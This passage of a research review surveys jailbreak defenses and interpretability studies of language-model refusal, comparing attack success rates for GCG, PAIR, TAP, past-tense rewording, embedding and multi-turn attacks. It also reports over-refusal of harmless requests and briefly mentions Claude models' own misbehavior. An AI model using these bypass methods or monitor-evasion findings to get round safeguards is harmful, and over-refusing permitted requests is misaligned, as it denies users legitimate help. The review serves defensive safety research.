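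| TAP, transferred from GPT-4 | 88.4% | 66.8% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

*ASR on the 200 standard behaviors, from Mazeika and colleagues.*

Mazeika and colleagues point out that R2D2 gained least against attacks unlike GCG, and they suggest training against several different attacks. But similarity to GCG doesn't fully explain the table, because the success rates of AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks fell by more than 75 points even though, unlike GCG, they use readable text.

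Ordinary refusal probably explains much of that drop, since Zephyr complied with 83.0% of plain requests and R2D2 with only 1.0%. AutoDAN and most human-written jailbreaks add text around a harmful request without changing its wording, so a model that has learned to recognize the request can still refuse. PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request, which makes it harder to recognize. The researchers would have needed a third model, with the same training on plain harmful requests but none on GCG attacks, to separate ordinary refusal from the effect of GCG.

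R2D2 also seems to have learned to treat gibberish in a prompt as a reason to refuse. It complied with 48.0% of HarmBench's requests about a supplied passage of text when there was no attack, but with 0.0% when a transferred GCG suffix, a string of gibberish, followed the request. On Llama 2 7B, the same kind of suffix raised compliance from 3.0% to 43.2%. Refusing gibberish works against any attack that produces it, but not against attacks that write fluent text.

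General over-refusal can't explain the differences between attacks, because a model that refused everything would have refused TAP's prompts too. Over-refusal could still account for part of the overall improvement.

The results may also depend on the starting model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied R2D2's method to Llama 2 7B, which already had safety training. GCG's success rate fell from 16.8% to 0.7%, and PAIR's fell from 17.7% to 6.5%. PAIR's rate dropped by almost two-thirds, compared with less than a fifth in HarmBench, although the two studies used different judges and training data.

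Another experiment by Chang and colleagues also suggests caution about results from a single starting model. When they replaced their models' safety data with the same amount of other public safety data, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely on which jailbreaks worked than models from different runs did. The difference in correlation hardly changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

### Circuit breakers

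Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both try to avoid depending on particular attacks by changing what happens inside the model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a harmful answer needs similar internal activity whichever prompt leads to it, so a defense that disrupts this activity should also work against unanticipated attacks. They called their method attack-agnostic.

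They trained a copy of the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. If h is the original model's internal activity and h′ is the copy's, the loss is

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ × ‖h − h′‖

The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when h and h′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so this term pushes the copy's activity away from the original's. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps the copy's activity close to the original's. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with both weighted equally.

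| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
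| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

*ASR on HarmBench requests, from Zou and colleagues.*

Circuit breakers defended against far more attacks than R2D2's training did, but not equally well. PAIR kept 34% of its original success rate on Mistral 7B and 40% on Llama 3 8B, the highest shares of any attack in the study, while GCG kept 13% and 6%. Zou and colleagues had also chosen the method's settings using static attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to them. When they trained the defense on one category of harm at a time, it worked best on similar categories.

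Over-refusal looks too small to explain these results. In a test on real user conversations, Mistral 7B refused 3.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and Llama 3 8B refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%.

The embedding attack in the last row changes the numbers that represent the input tokens, so it isn't limited to real words. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler showed that the original test had used a weak version of this attack. They replaced the optimizer and started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. These two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral 7B and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 8B. When they also judged 20 answers per request, taken at intervals during the search, the success rate reached 100% on both models.

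The last step gave the attacker 20 chances, so the 100% isn't directly comparable with the original figures. The same attack reached 100% on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B without circuit breakers. The result refutes the claim of high robustness to embedding attacks, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers fail against text prompts, and only someone with the model's weights can run the attack. Li and colleagues' study provides better evidence about text prompts. Its human testers broke a model protected by circuit breakers about half the time, but they did so over several turns, which Zou and colleagues hadn't designed the defense to handle.

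### Latent adversarial training

To describe latent adversarial training (LAT), let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into internal activity, and g the part that turns this activity into an answer. The version that Sheshadri and colleagues developed alternates between two steps:

- Find a disturbance δ, within a size limit, that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to produce a particular harmful answer.
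- Adjust the model's weights so that g(f(x) + δ) produces a refusal instead.

They applied the disturbances at several layers and only to the prompt's tokens. The training used plain harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts, so every text attack in the test was new to the model. They also included a model with ordinary refusal training on the same kind of requests, a control that the comparison of R2D2 with Zephyr lacks.

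| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With more refusal training | With refusal training and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

*Average ASR over three training runs, from Sheshadri and colleagues.*

Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate by about four-fifths, although it included no GCG prompts. PAIR's success rate rose by about 5 percentage points. The disturbances reduced both attacks' success rates. This supports the view that training on internal activity generalizes more widely than training on requests, but the third model's input embeddings were also disturbed, so the gain isn't due to LAT alone. On Llama 2 7B, embedding disturbances without LAT had already lowered PAIR's success rate to 3.0%.

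The judge is another weakness, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false. The rise under PAIR may therefore not be real. The model with disturbances still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but few of these were likely to look dangerous, and the test counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases. Such a test can miss over-refusal of borderline requests.

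*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that LAT covers too narrow a range of harmful behavior to defend against the variety of real jailbreaks. It proposes drawing more varied harmful answers from plain requests during training, without choosing the answers in advance.

### Requests in the past tense

A much simpler test is whether models still refuse after a small change in grammar. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. It repeated the test with questions about the future.

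| Model | Original request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

*ASR with GPT-4 as the judge, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion.*

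Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, because a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. R2D2 did worst, which fits the idea that it had learned to recognize gibberish and familiar wording.

The models rank similarly under the two tenses, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, but differently under an unrelated attack. GCG suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. Under the same judge, past-tense requests also succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 65% on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that developers had fixed known attacks in the newer model and left it open to new ones. The suffixes may also have worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

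The researchers suggest that the tenses differ because safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or because models may treat questions about history as more benign. Some answers to historical questions may also really be less harmful. The choice of judge matters here, since R2D2's past-tense attack success rate was 56% instead of 98% when Llama 3 70B was used as a second judge.

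Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. At 5% refusals, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

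General over-refusal could therefore plausibly explain the perfect scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement at 2%. The training clearly carried over to new requests in the same tense, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also helped against other attacks.

### Reasoning about safety rules

Training a model to apply written rules might generalize better than training it on examples of refusals. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models:

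1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave the model prompts together with the relevant safety rules and collected its reasoning and answers, keeping those that a second model with access to the rules rated well.
3. It removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the rest, so that the model learned to recall and apply them.
4. It used reinforcement learning, with the second model supplying rewards, to improve the reasoning.

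A model trained this way can work out what a disguised request means before deciding whether to answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model decodes an enciphered request, identifies the attempt to trick it and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was also better at answering harmless requests that look dangerous, so its resistance to jailbreaks is unlikely to come from over-refusal. OpenAI also reports that the training generalized strongly to safety situations outside the training data.

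The benefit varied widely between attacks. In Security Cube, ciphers almost never worked on o1-mini, but embedding the request in another task usually did. Past-tense requests worked as often on o1-mini as on GPT-4o mini, which answers without a long reasoning stage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that o1's reasoning often flagged a past-tense request as potentially harmful, but the model still answered because the question was historical. The answers were often less specific, which may be why the attack's success rate under the second judge was lower for both o1 models (50%) than for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (65% and 66%).

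These comparisons don't isolate the training method, because the o1 models differ from the GPT-4o models in other ways. The o1 models also had input filters, which may account for some of their apparent robustness. The filters were also less effective against past-tense requests, blocking an average of 27% of them compared with 78% of the original requests.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) examines whether ordinary refusal training leaves models unable to handle unfamiliar attacks or merely unreliable. It sampled several answers to each jailbreak prompt and found that choosing the best one improved safety considerably. The paper concludes that the models have enough safety knowledge, but that refusal training makes them rely on superficial shortcuts. However, chance could produce a similar pattern. A model that refuses at random 30% of the time has a 94% chance of refusing at least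 once in eight answers, even if it doesn't understand that the prompt is harmful.

### Training on several kinds of attack

Training against several attacks might protect a model more broadly than training against one. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods on Llama 3 8B. One of its test attacks, called inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text. The diffusion model receives a harmful answer and writes prompts that could plausibly have led to it.

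| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Embedding disturbances | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| GCG prompts and disturbances | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
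| Inpainting prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Inpainting prompts and disturbances | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

*ASR on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, and the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests answered, from Hu and colleagues. "Any attack" also counts repeated plain requests.*

Two rows show that training alone can reverse which model is more robust. The model trained with embedding disturbances completely resisted Best-of-N but failed on 88% of requests under inpainting. The model trained on inpainting prompts failed on 88% under Best-of-N but only 23% under inpainting. Both started from the same model, so neither pretraining nor ability can explain the difference.

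Hu and colleagues explain this by dividing the risk into two parts. The quantity that training should reduce is

R = E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

where the average, E, covers all prompts x that naturally lead to harmful answers y, and δ is the worst disturbance to a given prompt. Embedding disturbances deal with the maximum but leave the range of prompts narrow. Inpainting prompts widen the range but do little about the maximum. The researchers also prove that training on generated prompts gets the risk wrong by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average distance between the generated prompts and the natural ones. This guarantee is useful only if the generator imitates natural prompts closely.

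Combining the two methods covered both weaknesses. However, the combined model had trained on inpainting prompts for other requests, so its 32% shows that the training carried over to new requests, not to a new family of attacks. Hu and colleagues give past-tense and translated requests as examples of the problem they want to solve, but their main comparison doesn't test either.

Over-refusal explains some of the improvement over the untrained model, since most of the methods made the model answer fewer harmless requests. LAT lowered the share answered from 66.0% to 44.4%, a drop that did not appear with the easier requests Sheshadri and colleagues used. Circuit breakers show no such drop, but their training data included the harmless requests used in this test. Adding inpainting prompts to training on embedding disturbances cut the success rate of inpainting attacks from 88% to 32%. Over-refusal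 can't explain that change, because the model answered 46.4% of harmless requests with or without the added prompts.

The quality of the extra prompts mattered more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each harmful request and another on the 16 least effective. When both models complied with harmless requests at the same rate, the first resisted 78% of inpainting attacks and the second 39%. Training on only one effective prompt per request raised resistance to 46%.

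In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained defenses on equal numbers of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, plus harmless requests. They tested the defenses on 2,115 new prompts from nine attacks, six of which were not in the training data. Their own defense leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) to strengthen or weaken.

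With only 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, this defense raised the share of attacks that OpenChat 3.5 rejected from 43.2% to 97.4%. Over-refusal explains little of this gain, because the model still answered 97.0% of ordinary harmless requests, and its refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous rose only from 4.0% to 7.6%.

However, one attack could still succeed much more often than the overall figure suggests. About 56 of the 2,115 prompts still worked. If each of the nine attacks supplied the same number of prompts and every success came from one of them, that attack would succeed 24% of the time.

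Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 120 examples produced a model that rejected even more attacks, 99.6%, but answered only 10.8% of harmless requests. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.5% to 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. If Obidov and colleagues had not tested harmless requests, this model would have ranked as the most robust.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models on generated jailbreaks, including role-play and added prefixes and suffixes, and tested them partly on jailbreak attempts labeled by people. It also measured refusals of harmless requests. These tests help detect memorization of the training prompts and over-refusal, but new prompts aren't always new kinds of attack, and the test prompts may use some of the same disguises as the training prompts.

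In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to reduce Claude models' own misbehavior. Training on cases like those in a test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on a rather different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. These experiments didn't involve jailbreaks, and the audits may have covered behavior that the narrow training was unlikely to change.

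## Evidence from inside models: how different attacks get past refusal

Training a model against one attack often leaves it open to others, but training experiments don't show what each attack changes inside the model. Researchers with access to the weights can examine those changes directly. If every jailbreak disabled refusal in the same way, strengthening that weak point should help against all of them. But if attacks exploit different weak points, one model could resist adversarial suffixes better than another model does and still be more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

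### How researchers study activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, and revises the list at every layer. The activations at the last token of the prompt contain what the model needs to begin its answer, so many studies measure them at or near that point.

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They might add or subtract a pattern, copy activations from one prompt to another, or block the flow of information between two tokens. A random change of the same size is a good control, because any large change can spoil an answer, and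 a spoiled answer looks like a failed jailbreak.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one pattern that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (2, 0), because only the first number differs between the two kinds of request. The researchers calculated r at several layers and token positions, kept the version with the clearest effect on refusal, and called it the refusal direction.

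"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction associated with refusal from their activations made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, as when Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

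These two tests are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. They claim only to have shown that the direction exists, and they think their method for finding it could probably be improved. Disabling refusal by hand also doesn't show that jailbreak prompts disable it the same way.

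The researchers checked this for a single adversarial suffix on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The requests strongly activated the refusal direction both alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

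### How suffixes crowd out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this explanation with far more suffixes. They built 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the attack suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the attacks consistently failed. In 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks, copying the attention output at the markers from the successful attack to the failed one made most of the failed attacks work.

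To test whether the suffix only makes the model begin by agreeing, the researchers supplied an agreeing opening themselves and blocked the same flow of information again. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The result is consistent with Qi and colleagues' evidence that GCG does more than force an agreeing opening.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix dominates the last marker token with

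D = (c · a) / ‖a‖²

where a is the total attention output at that token in one layer and c is the part that comes from the suffix. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a suffix with a score near 1 supplies almost everything. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, and in some layers the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

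Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. In one of the later layers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks.

Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the markers reduced GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 points. The study covers only GCG and three small models. Since the hand-written jailbreak dominated the markers much less, this defense might do little against other attack families. A model that used it could then rise in a GCG ranking but barely move in a PAIR ranking.

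### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. They compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the request and at the last marker before the answer. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the last marker, activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last marker seem to reflect what the model is about to do.

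To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same shift could make the model refuse harmless requests. This partly answers the question Arditi and colleagues left open, since their direction seems to mainly represent refusal.

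Jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector that used Qwen2's own harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. So persuasion often seems to get past Qwen2's refusal even when the model's harmfulness signal stays strong.

*HARC* (2026) followed both signals under three attacks: DAN, a well-known role-play prompt; PAIR; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as code.

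| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Reversed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

*Effects of three attacks on internal signals, from* HARC*.*

According to *HARC*, the signals return too late under DAN and PAIR to change the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found a harm signal during harmful answers. The PAIR result is harder to explain if refusal depends on a single direction, because the attack worked even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began. The result also contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' result for persuasion, a technique that PAIR often uses. PAIR can also reword the request until it seems harmless, which may explain the difference.

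*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise treats recognizing harm and refusing as separate steps, and it identifies internal states that researchers can alter to change how often a model refuses.

Supplied openings act at yet another point, after the prompt, so they can't change the prompt's activations. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that changes in the first half of the response were enough to break refusal, while equally large changes in the second half did almost nothing. Restoring the model's own refusal state brought refusals up to 74% on held-out requests. Kwon attributes the attack's success mostly to a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text in front of it. A monitor that reads only the prompt's activations would still detect the harmful request despite a supplied opening, but an attack that changes those activations, as GCG does,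 might evade it.

### How a conversation makes an answer look harmless

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo on Llama 3 8B, with and without circuit breakers. They took the final harmful answers from five successful conversations and changed only the text before each one, so any difference in the activations had to come from that earlier text.

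Researchers trained probes that could tell harmful from harmless answers in ordinary single-turn exchanges with at least 99.7% accuracy. The probes classified many more of the final answer's tokens as harmful when it followed a direct request than when it followed the full conversation. Adding just one earlier exchange usually reduced the number of tokens classified as harmful sharply.

The researchers got nearly the same results when they put the whole conversation into one prompt, so the division into turns mattered very little. This is consistent with Ha and colleagues' success with single-prompt versions of human jailbreaks. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others.

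This could explain why circuit breakers work much less well against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. In the same study, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% with circuit breakers across a range of single-turn attacks. If circuit breakers respond to activations that look harmful, a conversation that keeps the activations looking harmless won't trigger them.

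However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes, trained only on single-turn exchanges, may have reacted to some other feature of long conversations. Their detailed analysis also covers only five attacks, all successful.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

The accounts so far suggest that attack families work differently, but attacks could still reach the same weak point by different routes. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, make the strongest case for this. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change in activations that it caused:

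v = mean(activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

They then subtracted this vector from the activations during other jailbreaks that had worked. If two attacks had nothing in common, undoing the effect of one should not stop the other.

In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. They also mostly pointed away from the harmfulness direction, so the researchers repeated the test after removing that direction from each vector.

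| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

*Share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after the researchers subtracted each kind of vector, from Ball and colleagues.*

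Subtracting a vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the other types. Even the vector for GCG's gibberish suffixes worked against readable jailbreaks. Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much less effective in every model except MPT 7B, where it made almost no difference. The paper gives the same residual average and spread for the two Llama 3 models, so one of those entries may be a copying error. The Llama results are also based on less data, with two or three types of jailbreak and at most 50 examples per model.

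The results in the table could also reflect a general increase in refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness could have a similar effect, which would stop any jailbreak, however it worked. The side effects give this explanation some support, since subtracting the vectors lowered Qwen1.5 14B's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points, although the Llama models lost at most 5.

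How much a jailbreak suppressed the harmfulness signal also didn't predict how often it succeeded. One of the prompts that suppressed the signal most, which hides the request among several writing tasks, succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play prompt suppressed it much less but succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harmfulness signal is the main shared mechanism but not the only one. They didn't test many-shot or multi-turn attacks.

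In the 2024 version of the study, Ball and colleagues also found that activations cluster by jailbreak type. GCG formed its own cluster even though its suffixes varied from request to request. Attacks can therefore have distinct internal effects and still share a component.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether each attack would succeed. For attacks included in their training data, the probes were correct more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

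The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning did consistently better on the omitted attacks. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

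But the probes could also fail this test if the attacks shared a mechanism. Suppose one attack works on 90% of requests and another on 10%. A probe that learned only to tell the two attacks apart would be right 90% of the time on these familiar attacks, but it couldn't predict whether a new one would work. The study's causal tests are more informative. Using the probes to guide changes to the activations changed how often the models complied, and probes that could learn curved patterns had larger and more reliable effects than those limited to a single straight direction.

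Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, questioned whether refusal has a single direction at all. Instead of comparing averages, they used an optimization method to search for directions that affect refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

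λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone controls refusal.

Directions at right angles can still influence each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others change, and found several. This is consistent with the finding that removing one direction breaks refusal, because refusal might need all of them. But they found the directions by optimization rather than by studying jailbreak prompts, so their results don't show that different attacks use different directions.

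*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model lacking an ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, alongside features specific to each kind. If jailbreak vectors behave similarly, they could all restore refusal in Ball and colleagues' test even though the attacks differ in other ways.

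In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), one expert found that three attacks that put a template before the request all avoid triggering refusal in the same way, while TAP, which rewrites the request, avoids it differently. On balance, most single-turn attacks probably weaken a common refusal process, but they act on it at different points and to different degrees.

### Larger and newer models

Arditi and colleagues tested the largest models in this section, with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied the refusal direction itself, not how jailbreaks affect it. The studies that compare attacks mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, released in 2025 or earlier.

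Later work has repeated parts of the basic result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction, and used this finding to train models to refuse even when the direction is missing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 can reason before it answers, but the measurements come from the prompt, before any reasoning begins. If a model decides during its reasoning whether to refuse, it could have weak points that these measurements miss.

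### Mechanisms and rank reversals

Separate mechanisms would explain rank reversals easily. Suppose that a model refuses only if it recognizes the harm, with probability h, and then acts on it, with probability f. The attack succeeds with probability

1 − h × f

Suppose also that a disguise lowers only h and role-play lowers only f, with the other probability staying at 1. If model A has an h of 0.9 against the disguise and an f of 0.5 against role-play, the disguise succeeds 10% of the time and role-play 50%. If model B has an h of 0.6 and an f of 0.8, the disguise succeeds 40% of the time and role-play 20%. Model A is then more robust against the disguise, and model B is more robust against role-play.

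Two models can keep the same ranking under attacks that work through separate mechanisms, because one model could be better at both of the steps the attacks target. The ranking can also reverse when the attacks share a mechanism. For example, both attacks could suppress the same refusal signal, with one suppressing it more strongly in model A and the other more strongly in model B.

A single model's resistance to the same attack can also change. When Park and colleagues gave models different personalities, the attack success rate varied with where the models' activations fell along an axis related to refusal. A probe based on this axis separated successful from failed jailbreaks with a score of at least 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a prompt can become more effective without exploiting a new weakness.

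The studies of internal mechanisms rarely compare how models rank, but Ball and colleagues' success rates include some large reversals.

| Jailbreak | Vicuna 13B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against the usual refusal wording | 83.5% | 32.4% |
| Role-play as an evil confidant | 84.4% | 65.3% |
| Request hidden among writing tasks | 32.7% | 62.8% |
| Required opening for the answer | 66.5% | 86.1% |

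*ASR on 352 harmful requests, from Ball and colleagues.*

Jailbreaks also seem to work differently inside these two models. They suppressed the harmfulness signal most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B, and removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors mattered a great deal for Vicuna but hardly at all for MPT. This difference may help explain the reversals, but Ball and colleagues didn't test that. Their method might also have measured harmfulness poorly in MPT, which would make jailbreaks seem to work differently there even if they don't.

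A direct test would start with two models whose robustness ranking reverses between two attacks, and measure the harm and refusal signals in both models under each attack. Researchers could then strengthen whichever signal looked weaker and check whether the ranking changed back. The test would also show whether equal success rates have the same cause. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses.

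## Tests of deployed systems with input and output filters

Most people use closed models as part of a product that includes other safeguards. Tests conducted through a developer's service measure system-level robustness, which is the resistance of the whole product, rather than model-level robustness, which is the resistance of the model alone. Products can rank differently from the models inside them.

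### What surrounds the model

A request to a commercial chatbot may pass through several safeguards. An input filter, often a smaller language model trained as a classifier, checks the prompt and can block it before the main model runs. An output filter checks the answer and can cut it off. A reasoning monitor checks the hidden text that a model writes before answering, and an activation monitor applies a probe to the model's internal activity. The developer can also limit a user's requests, review past conversations or suspend the account, as happened during GAO's tests.

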